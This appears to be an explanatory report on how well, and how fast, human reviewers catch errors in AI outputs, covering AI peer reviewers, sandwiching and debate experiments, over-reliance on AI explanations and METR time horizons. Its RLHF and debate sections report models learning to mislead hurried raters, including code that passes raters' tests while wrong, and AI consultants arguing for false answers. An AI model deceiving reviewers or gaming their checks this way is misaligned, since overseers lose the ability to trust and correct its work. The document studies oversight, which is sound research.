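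Telling reviewers what to look for can matter even more. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared ordinary peer review with reviews by early-career researchers who used an online tool based on CONSORT, a reporting guideline for randomised trials. They assessed nine items in each of 119 manuscripts. They caught 84% of the inadequately reported items, while ordinary reviewers caught 19%. They also wrongly flagged 37% of the adequate items, compared with 20% for ordinary reviewers. The comparison favours the tool, because it required a judgement on every item, while ordinary reviewers choose what to comment on. But early-career reviewers could evidently find most of these omissions when they knew to check for them.

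### How far reviewers agree

Journals use several reviewers partly to cover different kinds of expertise, and the reviewers' criticisms do differ greatly. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They split the published reviews into individual criticisms and had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then judged 2,960 human and AI criticisms for correctness, significance and supporting evidence. This took 469 hours, or an average of 4.3 hours each time a scientist assessed one paper's reviews, which is about as long as people say it takes to write a single review.

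On average, a human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that another human reviewer of the same paper had raised. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, although Kim and colleagues limited it to five criticisms per paper and the human reviews averaged 8.8. The AI reviewers criticised the same part of the paper for 64.2% of a human reviewer's points, compared with 43.8% for another human, but often made a different criticism of it.

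Kim and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-5.4, to classify which criticisms matched, because there were 65,704 pairs to compare. Its labels agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a test set, but it wrongly matched 3.2% of the pairs that differed. Only about 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers truly match, so roughly half of the model's raw matches between human reviews would be false. The researchers corrected for these false matches statistically, which leaves wide margins of error.

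The 25.8% measures agreement on criticisms, so it shouldn't be treated as a rate of error detection, as capture-recapture would, even though it is close to the roughly 30% of planted errors that reviewers found in the *BMJ* trial. A reviewer may have noticed a problem but thought it too minor to mention, or may have left the statistics to a colleague who knows more about them. Some criticisms are also wrong. The scientists rejected about 8% of those from each paper's best human reviewer and 21% of those from the worst. Agreement was higher on important criticisms. One AI reviewer raised 36% of the human reviewers' points that the scientists judged correct, highly significant and well supported.

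Low overlap is good evidence that one reviewer leaves out many points that another expert would make. Like capture-recapture, it can't show how many serious errors both reviewers missed. These papers had all been published, so the study excludes manuscripts rejected on reviewers' advice.

Together, the three AI reviewers raised 46% of a human reviewer's points, less than the 61% they would have covered if each had an independent 27% chance of raising each point. Pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched about six times as often as pairs from two humans, so agreement among AI reviewers is weak evidence that they have found everything. The limit of five criticisms also reduced their coverage. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit to fifteen for GPT-5.4, the model's coverage of the best-supported human criticisms rose from 27% to 42%.

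The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer. Of the scientists' 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, 54 were about ignorance of a field's norms, the most common complaint. One AI reviewer faulted a particle physics paper for not releasing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, but CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, normally keeps that material internal. Another 46 comments said the AI reviewers' demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 said an AI reviewer had claimed something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, one AI reviewer said an air-quality study had ignored a known bias, which the study had corrected with a numbered equation.

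Someone who knows the paper can easily refute the last kind of mistake. Recognising that a demand is unreasonable takes knowledge of the field, so experts have to spend time on these false alarms. But the AI reviewers also opened the submitted code, which people tend to skip. One scientist who was impressed by this admitted not doing so regularly because it would take too long.

### Timing reviewers with AI help

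FactReview is an AI system that extracts a paper's claims and checks them against the literature, the paper's derivations and its code, which it runs where possible. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) timed ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience as they reviewed 36 papers. Three different students reviewed each paper: one unaided, one with a report from OpenAI's coding agent Codex and one with a report from FactReview.

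| Condition | Minutes per review | Issues found | Issues per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 95.6 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| With Codex | 33.7 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| With FactReview | 24.8 | 9.4 | 22.7 |

The times include reading the AI report and checking its evidence, but not the time the system took to produce the report, which was limited to an hour per paper. The differences are large, and because the same papers were compared across conditions, they aren't due to some papers being harder than others. But with only ten students, a few unusually fast or careful ones could noticeably change the averages, and experts might gain less from the help.

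The scoring may also favour FactReview. Yue and colleagues counted only issues on a reference list, which was based on claims that FactReview's own software had drafted. Annotators removed invalid claims, added missing ones and judged each claim themselves, but the list may still contain more of the problems that FactReview is good at finding. One paper that Yue and colleagues describe in detail had 36 reference issues. If that is typical, even the students with FactReview found only about a quarter of the listed issues.

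In a separate exercise without AI help, the students tried to decide whether each claim they had identified was sound. They marked 54% as unverified. In a measurement of verification time, those are censored observations, because the students stopped without a verdict and more time or expertise might have produced one. FactReview left 31% of the same claims unverified, though the students and the system often disagreed when they had identified the same claim.

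FactReview's reports covered 77% of the confirmed issues that students had found on their own, so a reviewer who relied only on the report would miss nearly a quarter of them. Students reviewing with FactReview could also look for problems themselves, but they spent an average of 25 minutes on the report, the evidence and the paper combined.

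## Sandwiching experiments, 2021 to 2026

AI help let students review papers faster, but novices may still reach different verdicts from experts. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching to measure how much of this gap AI help can close. Researchers pick a task at which an AI model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get trustworthy answers from the model without help from the experts, who only judge the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues recount Cotra's example, in which people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model.

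Experts grade the work in these experiments. No one will be able to grade it on tasks that are beyond every expert, so researchers hope to find effective methods while experts can still check the results.

In Cotra's full proposal, the non-experts train or prompt the model until they are satisfied with it. Most experiments are simpler. Non-experts answer questions with and without help, and researchers compare both scores with experts' scores. If non-experts get 50% right alone and 70% with help, and experts get 90%, the help has closed half of the gap.

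The fraction of the gap between novices and experts that AI help closes depends on the time allowed. Suppose an unaided novice takes an hour on average to find an error, a novice with AI help takes 20 minutes, and an expert takes 10 minutes. After 10 minutes, the three groups have found 15%, 39% and 63% of the errors, so the help closes half the gap. After an hour, they have found 63%, 95% and nearly 100%, so the help closes 87% of it. Most sandwiching experiments set a single time limit, or let people stop when they like, and report accuracy, so each experiment gives only one point on each group's curve of errors found over time.

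### Too little time or too little expertise

Bowman and colleagues tried the sandwiching design with two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and participants answered these without a time limit. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes per question. For help, participants chatted with a language model that often made mistakes.

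| | MMLU, no timer | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Expert reference | 90% | 94% |

The help closed a little over half the gap to the expert reference score on MMLU and a little under two thirds on QuALITY. But the MMLU reference is only an estimate of what a committee of experts would score, and the QuALITY reference comes from people who had unlimited time. Any fluent reader with a college education should be able to answer QuALITY's questions, so its "experts" differed from its "non-experts" mainly in how much time they had.

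One participant scored 89% on QuALITY in five minutes without help, apparently by speed-reading. Bowman and colleagues excluded this participant and another who scored 84% on MMLU, because sandwiching needs participants who lack something the model can provide. The exclusions make sense for testing whether the model helps, but they remove the people who best show how much reviewers vary. They left four participants per task, each answering 100 questions in each condition.

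Participants' confidence rose along with their accuracy, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Their combined answers were overconfident at the top of the confidence scale, where 81% were right on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

A later analysis casts some doubt on how much participants checked the model's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that participants did worse on MMLU questions when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. They suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that talking to the model did harm. But if this explanation is right, part of the benefit came from people and the model knowing different things, and that part would shrink as models came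 to know more.

GPQA, a data set from 2023, is a better test of missing expertise. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts with full web access spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

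If people guess whenever they can't work out the answer, the non-experts worked out about 12% of the questions and the experts 53%. If the non-experts' share grew in proportion to the time they spent, they would need about three hours per question to catch up. But they might never catch up, because web pages can't replace years of training in the time anyone would spend. An average score at one average time is consistent with both possibilities.

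The hardest versions of both data sets exaggerate these gaps on purpose. GPQA Diamond keeps 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. The hard subset of QuALITY keeps questions that readers with unlimited time got right and most readers with 45 seconds' access to the story got wrong. Such questions are useful for testing whether help works, but not for estimating how often ordinary work is this hard to check.

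### Debates in front of human judges

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate on the hard QuALITY questions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers and quoted short passages from it. A judge who couldn't read the story asked questions and chose an answer. For comparison, other judges talked to a single consultant who had read the story but argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

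The judges had no time limit, but each extra round cost them points. Their score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability they gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times they chose to continue. Someone who says 50% at the start and leaves scores −1. The judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. At that price for their attention, debates were worth listening to, but the consultants' judges would have done better to toss a coin and go home.

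The penalty for extra rounds also affected accuracy. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond to their reasoning. Their accuracy therefore reflects how long they were willing to continue as well as how well they could judge. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for another round in these cases.

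Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the correct one (74%). Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. Better models may be better at deceiving judges. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more with stronger AI consultants and so became less accurate.

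*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19, on which many of them already had opinions. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after an AI debate and fell from 61% to 60% after talking to an AI consultant. Consultancy still tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right. Debate therefore looks better than listening to one adviser who may be lying, but this is a weak baseline because nobody would choose an adviser who is wrong half the time.

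### Training an AI on hurried verdicts

Reviewers' verdicts can also change the outputs they will see later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters are in a hurry, training can favour errors that take a long time to find.

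Suppose raters have ten minutes per output. Half the model's errors take an average of 2 minutes to find, and the other half take an average of an hour. The raters catch 99% of the quick ones and 15% of the slow ones, or 57% overall. Because they miss 85% of the slow errors and hardly any quick ones, a model that learns to produce outputs they approve will end up with nearly all its remaining errors being slow ones. The raters will then catch only about 15% of errors in the same ten minutes, even if the model is wrong as often as before.

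This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Raters given an hour would catch 63% of the slow errors, but errors that take days to find would still earn approval. The model can also earn approval by being right more often, so the effect should be worst on tasks where that is difficult.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how often raters approved wrong outputs before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a two-choice QuALITY question, along with its argument for that answer, and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run tests on it. The models that answered questions about stories were trained on either ratings of similar arguments or general preferences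 from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI responses.

| Task and feedback | Time limit | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, general preferences | 3 minutes | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 30% | 48% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. Raters put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). On the stories, the trained models' arguments led raters to approve more than half of the wrong answers, a worse result than they would have got by tossing a coin.

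The programming results most closely match the mechanism in the example. In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the data set. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests.

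If the students could eventually have found every error, the figures imply that the mean time to find one rose from about 8 minutes to 14, and that they would have needed 16 or 17 minutes to catch as many as before. If training instead produced errors the students couldn't find at all, extra time would not have helped. Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task and did not vary the raters' ability, so their results fit both explanations.

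None of the models learned from the timed raters' verdicts. The programming reward was a stand-in for those verdicts, and one of the story models learned from ratings people made without a time limit. So the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hurrying.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a bigger problem with the training: the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model that predicted the ratings was never given the stories. Training could therefore teach the story models to sound right, with little chance of making them more accurate. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They corrected only one of the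 three settings and didn't repeat the human ratings.

The ratings are still good evidence that people with only a few minutes catch far fewer of some models' errors than of others', but weak evidence that ordinary training causes this difference. The corrected run also fits the arithmetic above, because a model that could read the story could earn approval honestly.

### Twenty minutes of searching

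Perhaps people would do better with more time and access to outside sources. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up.

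Participants got 73% right with the suggestions and 74% without. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting all of them would have been at least as accurate as about 1,700 hours of searching. A separate group of ten people who searched without AI help also averaged 73%, although their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. The average is rough because the group was small, but the range suggests some non-experts are much better than others at this kind of search.

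Participants gave probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it and after searching. Searching made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, someone who confirms one detail in the AI's explanation may take this as support for its conclusion.

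This is a problem for the detection curve, which can only rise because it assumes that reviewers who find an error will continue to recognize it as one. A reviewer who is initially suspicious of a wrong answer can also come to accept it after twenty minutes of selective reading. For verdicts that depend on weighing evidence, researchers need to check whether more time makes people more accurate.

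Twenty minutes may have been too short. Recchia and colleagues told the second wave of participants that they could take longer and paid them $15 for each correct answer, but few used the extra time.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, chatting with a model for a few minutes per question raised 192 people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. That is a large improvement over working alone, but the model alone scored 75%, so people would have done slightly better by simply accepting its answers. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong.

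### Which kinds of help make people too trusting

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested nine kinds of AI help with fact-checking. People judged whether single sentences from an AI's responses were accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, they were right 75% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 88% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least sure of its verdict. On those, it was right 61% of the time, and unaided people averaged 67%.

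Only one kind of help significantly improved on that. People who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, got 73% right. Adding the reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right, but over-reliance made them less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. An AI debate didn't help either, perhaps because people had so much to read.

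People took longer with every kind of help than without it, including quotations alone, the kind that worked. The benefit of quotations alone needs confirmation, because with nine comparisons there is about a one in five chance of getting at least one result this strong by luck.

In the next round of experiments, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. By then the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the same sentences had risen from 67% to 74%. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70%. If the earlier benefit was real, the quotations brought unpractised raters to about the accuracy of practised ones, but helped little once raters had practice. That would be a small sandwiching result, with practice in place of expertise.

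Having people check only the sentences where the AI was unsure was more clearly worthwhile. People judged these 280 sentences, 15% of the total, with the help of the quotations. Using their majority verdicts on these sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy from 88% to 91%. However, several people checked each sentence, and Jain and colleagues used the same data to choose the cut-off for counting the AI as unsure.

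Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured time and accuracy in an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They asked 162 people to check 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation by another AI.

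| Material | Seconds per correct verdict | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are approximate. They are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

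Explanations cut the time by 45%, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people who read explanations accepted nearly every answer and missed about 60% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy obscured this, because accepting every answer without checking would have scored 70%. An answer accepted by someone who had read an explanation had a 21% chance of being wrong, compared with 11% for people who had the article and 9% for those who had the paragraphs. All three groups were about equally confident.

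The paragraphs cut the time by 28% without this loss. People who used them rejected more correct answers, so they may have caught errors partly because they were more inclined to reject answers in general. On answers that summarised or combined information, people were most accurate with the full article, though not significantly more accurate than with the paragraphs.

The explanations may have been unusually misleading because Irons and colleagues instructed the AI to justify whatever answer it received, although it sometimes argued against the wrong ones anyway. But Jain and colleagues saw the same over-reliance with an assistant that did its own research and reached its own verdict. In both experiments, people did better when the AI found the evidence and let them draw the conclusion.

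### Measuring the whole curve

Irons and colleagues analysed times only for correct verdicts and let participants choose how long to spend. Their results therefore can't show how many more errors participants who read explanations would have caught with another minute. To find out, researchers would have to set several time limits for each level of expertise.

Such an experiment might use laypeople, scientists from a neighbouring field and specialists, with limits of 5, 15, 45 and 135 minutes, each with and without AI help, for a total of 24 combinations. Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 wrong outputs per combination, and measuring false alarms takes as many correct ones. This requires about 4,600 reviews and up to 3,800 hours, with specialists doing a third of both. The maximum time is a little over twice the searching time in Recchia and colleagues'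 experiment.

None of the experiments described here varies both time and expertise. QuALITY compares short and unlimited reading times for similar readers, and GPQA compares experts with non-experts. Wen and colleagues suggest studying raters of different ability in future work. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of whether extra time helps or harms reviewers who start out believing the wrong answer.

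Giving everyone 135 minutes and asking for a provisional verdict at each of the earlier limits would cut the reviewing time to about 2,600 hours. However, people who have written down a verdict may defend it later, and people who know they have two hours may waste the first five minutes. Researchers could check for both problems by giving some reviewers only the short limits. Errors that take specialists days to find would need another method, since few specialists would agree to spend days on each of several hundred outputs.

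## Task-length evaluations and checking time, 2025 to 2026

METR has timed skilled people on software tasks rated at one second to 30 hours, a much wider range than any sandwiching experiment covers. These people were doing tasks rather than checking anyone's work, but anyone who times reviewers will have to decide, as METR did, how to treat people who give up, how much expertise to require and how much a few dozen long tasks can show.

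### Calculating a time horizon

METR designed its 50% time horizon to compare AI models released years apart on a single scale. It measures how long people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model can work, since AI agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first hired and timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. Picking out the shell script from four file names took 3 seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies took 8 hours. Altogether, people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

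Kwa and colleagues then gave each task a single length, the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. METR researcher David Rein explains in an AXRP podcast interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that some people take much longer than others and METR didn't want them to dominate the estimate. For 21 tasks without timed attempts, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

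Finally, they ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability are roughly five times shorter, which would be 22 minutes for o3 and implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86. On that curve, o3 would complete 64% of 55-minute tasks and 36% of 220-minute tasks.

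Researchers could draw the same curve for reviewers by plotting the chance of a correct verdict against the time experts need to check each output. But 50% would be a poor threshold, because guessing gives the right accept-or-reject verdict half the time, whereas it almost never produces a working program. A study of reviewers would need a higher threshold, or it could require them to point out the error.

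The 25% gap that METR reports between the geometric mean and the ordinary mean understates how much people's times differ. Each timed task had only about 3.5 successful attempts, and such a small group often includes no one very slow. If times are lognormal, a 25% gap in groups of that size implies a gap of about 37% in a large group, where one person in ten would take at least 2.75 times the median. An organisation that used geometric means to budget reviewers' time would therefore fall well short of the hours it needed.

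### Running out of long tasks

In their original data, Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster, and the tasks are now almost too easy to measure what the models can do.

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. On this set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

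Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

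METR published its newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It used additional tasks, some much longer than any in the old set and some more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is two and a half times the length at which the old measurements became unreliable.

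Software scored every task in METR's original set, so METR needed people's time only to find out how long the work took. The new open-ended tasks also took people's time to score. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers had to judge the designs themselves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, which is a kind of verification, and did worse than people.

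Researchers timing reviewers would run out of long cases even sooner. Having three reviewers check each of 31 outputs, at 20 hours per check, would take 1,860 hours, nearly three quarters of all the human time that went into the original time horizons. They might be tempted to estimate the long times instead, as METR did.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people matter less for METR's trend than they would for a study of reviewers. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the rate of growth stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human times. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, although an error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Someone deciding how many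 reviewers to hire needs the number of hours, so an error like that would affect their answer. The trend could also be wrong if the error grows with task length, for example because METR found stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more of METR's data.

### Reviewers who give up

People made 558 attempts at METR's longer tasks and succeeded in 286. METR excluded the 272 failed attempts when it calculated how long the tasks take, reasoning that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. However, some presumably failed because the task was hard and they ran out of time or patience. Excluding those attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

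When people don't finish a task, their attempts are censored observations, which still set a lower limit on the time needed. Survival analysis can use such observations. Medical researchers developed it because many patients are still alive when a trial ends. METR acknowledges that including failed attempts would raise its estimates of task length. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

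Suppose five reviewers check the same output. Three reach a correct verdict, after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and two give up after 8 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2 hours, but only two of the five reviewers had succeeded by then, so 2 hours isn't long enough for a typical reviewer.

The Kaplan-Meier method keeps all five. Each time someone succeeds, it calculates what share of the people still working at that moment did not succeed, and multiplies these shares together:

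| Time of success | Reviewers still working | Share who continue | Estimated share without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 2/3 | 40% |

The last column falls below 50% at 4 hours, so the Kaplan-Meier median is 4 hours, twice the geometric mean. The column then stays at 40% because no other reviewer succeeds. The data are insufficient to estimate the verification time at 80% reliability or the average time, because the last two reviewers might have needed another hour or might never have finished.

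In this example, the method gives the same result as counting. It becomes more useful, and riskier, when people give up early. Suppose one of the two gives up after 3 hours instead of 8. Only two people are then still working when the last success comes at 4 hours, so that success cuts the share without a verdict from 60% to 30%. The estimated share who succeed within 4 hours rises from 60% to 70% because one person left early.

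The method assumes that reviewers who stopped would have done as well as those who continued, if they had kept going. This is reasonable for a reviewer whose shift ended, but not for one who gave up because they were lost. If the reviewer who left after 3 hours would never have succeeded, the true share at 4 hours is 60%, and if they were about to succeed, it is 80%. Researchers should therefore record why each reviewer stopped. They can also fix everyone's time limit in advance and pay people to use all of it, so that fewer stop for reasons related to their progress.

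Reviewers can also finish with the wrong verdict. Suppose the last two reviewers accept the faulty output after half an hour instead of giving up after 8 hours. If researchers treat them as censored, the method assumes that they would have gone on to find the error like everyone else. The median falls to 2 hours, and the estimated share who succeed within 4 hours rises to 100%. But these two have stopped looking, so they should count as never finding the error, which puts the median back at 4 hours. In a study of review, this mistake could do more harm than any other in the analysis, since careless reviewers would make the output look quick to check.

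Rein points out that METR would need more people per task to make good use of failures. With five reviewers, adding or removing one can move the median by hours. But researchers who can't afford many reviewers can at least publish the time and outcome of every attempt, including the failures.

### The price of 99% reliability

An organisation checking AI-written medical advice or security code may want reviewers who catch 99% of serious errors. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

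A simple calculation would give the number 300. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 different tasks in a row. So 300 straight successes are just enough to conclude, at the usual 95% confidence, that the model succeeds at least 99% of the time. A single failure raises the requirement to more than 470 tasks. By the same calculation, 50 straight successes show only that the success rate is at least 94%.

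A reviewer would have to catch the error in each of 300 faulty outputs. At eight hours per check, this would take one reviewer 2,400 hours, considerably more than a year of full-time work, and it would cover outputs of only one length. Several reviewers could share the work, but the result would then describe the group, and a careless member could easily go unnoticed.

The outputs also have to differ from one another. METR warns that a narrow set of tasks could leave out the kind that an AI would fail at in practice. Planting five kinds of error 60 times each would give much weaker evidence than planting 300 unrelated errors.

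Almost all of the answer key must be right. If 2% of METR's tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The equivalent mistake in testing reviewers is an output that researchers wrongly believe contains an error. If 2% of the supposedly faulty outputs were fine, a perfect reviewer would score 98%, and the verification time at 99% reliability would appear infinite, which would look exactly like a limit on the reviewer's expertise.

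Reading the 99% point off a fitted curve avoids the expense but is unreliable. The curve above would put o3's 99% horizon at 32 seconds, but that figure depends very little on results from 32-second tasks, because the curve has only two parameters and both are fitted to the whole range of tasks. METR notes that a model can even lower its 80% horizon by getting better at tasks it usually fails, because this flattens the curve.

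The shape of the curve may be wrong too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible one to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Human time is a useful scale, but equal steps on it aren't equally difficult for AI, and this probably applies to AI reviewers too.

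### Whose time to measure

Kwa and colleagues also tested AI agents on some of METR's own pull requests. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the maintainers did. Both groups were skilled programmers, but the maintainers knew the code. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

A difference of this size could outweigh most others in a study of reviewers. If familiarity helps with checking as much as it does with fixing, an output that a maintainer can check in 30 minutes might take an equally talented newcomer 2.5 to 9 hours. METR handles this by consistently using people who are new to the material, and describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire could do in two hours. Studies of review should state which group they timed, and preferably time both, since companies usually want to know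 about people who already work there.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a further objection to measuring difficulty by time. Most people who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand take a couple of minutes. People who can solve a certain kind of differential equation may take just as long, but there are far fewer of them. Timing only people who can do each task makes the two look equally hard. Rein replied that METR separates out expertise on purpose. AI models already answer questions that few people can, yet fail at longer, more ordinary jobs, and METR wants to measure what they lack.

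Leaving out people who fail works for METR but not for a study of review. If only twelve people in the world can check a proof, and each would need two hours, such a study would report the two hours and omit the more important number, twelve. For each output, a study of review needs to measure verification time at several levels of expertise and the share of people at each level who ever reach the right verdict.

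Some long checks are easy to divide. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. Ten reviewers can likewise split 600 citations and finish in a tenth of the time. They can't split an argument this way if every step depends on the ones before. So if two outputs each take 60 hours to check, one may be much more likely than the other to be checked by the end of the week.

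### Is checking easier than doing?

METR's data can't show whether the time a task takes predicts the time needed to check it, though its thousands of hours of timed work would be very valuable if that were so. Kwa and colleagues chose tasks that software could score, which favored tasks that take little effort to check, and a passing score doesn't always mean the work has been fully checked. METR's *Notes*, for instance, reports that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI-written pull requests that pass a popular benchmark's tests.

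In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A team may need years to build a large website, but anyone can see within minutes whether it works. Wei also argued that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests, can make checking easier. He acknowledged exceptions, such as an essay full of dubious claims, which takes longer to fact-check than to write.

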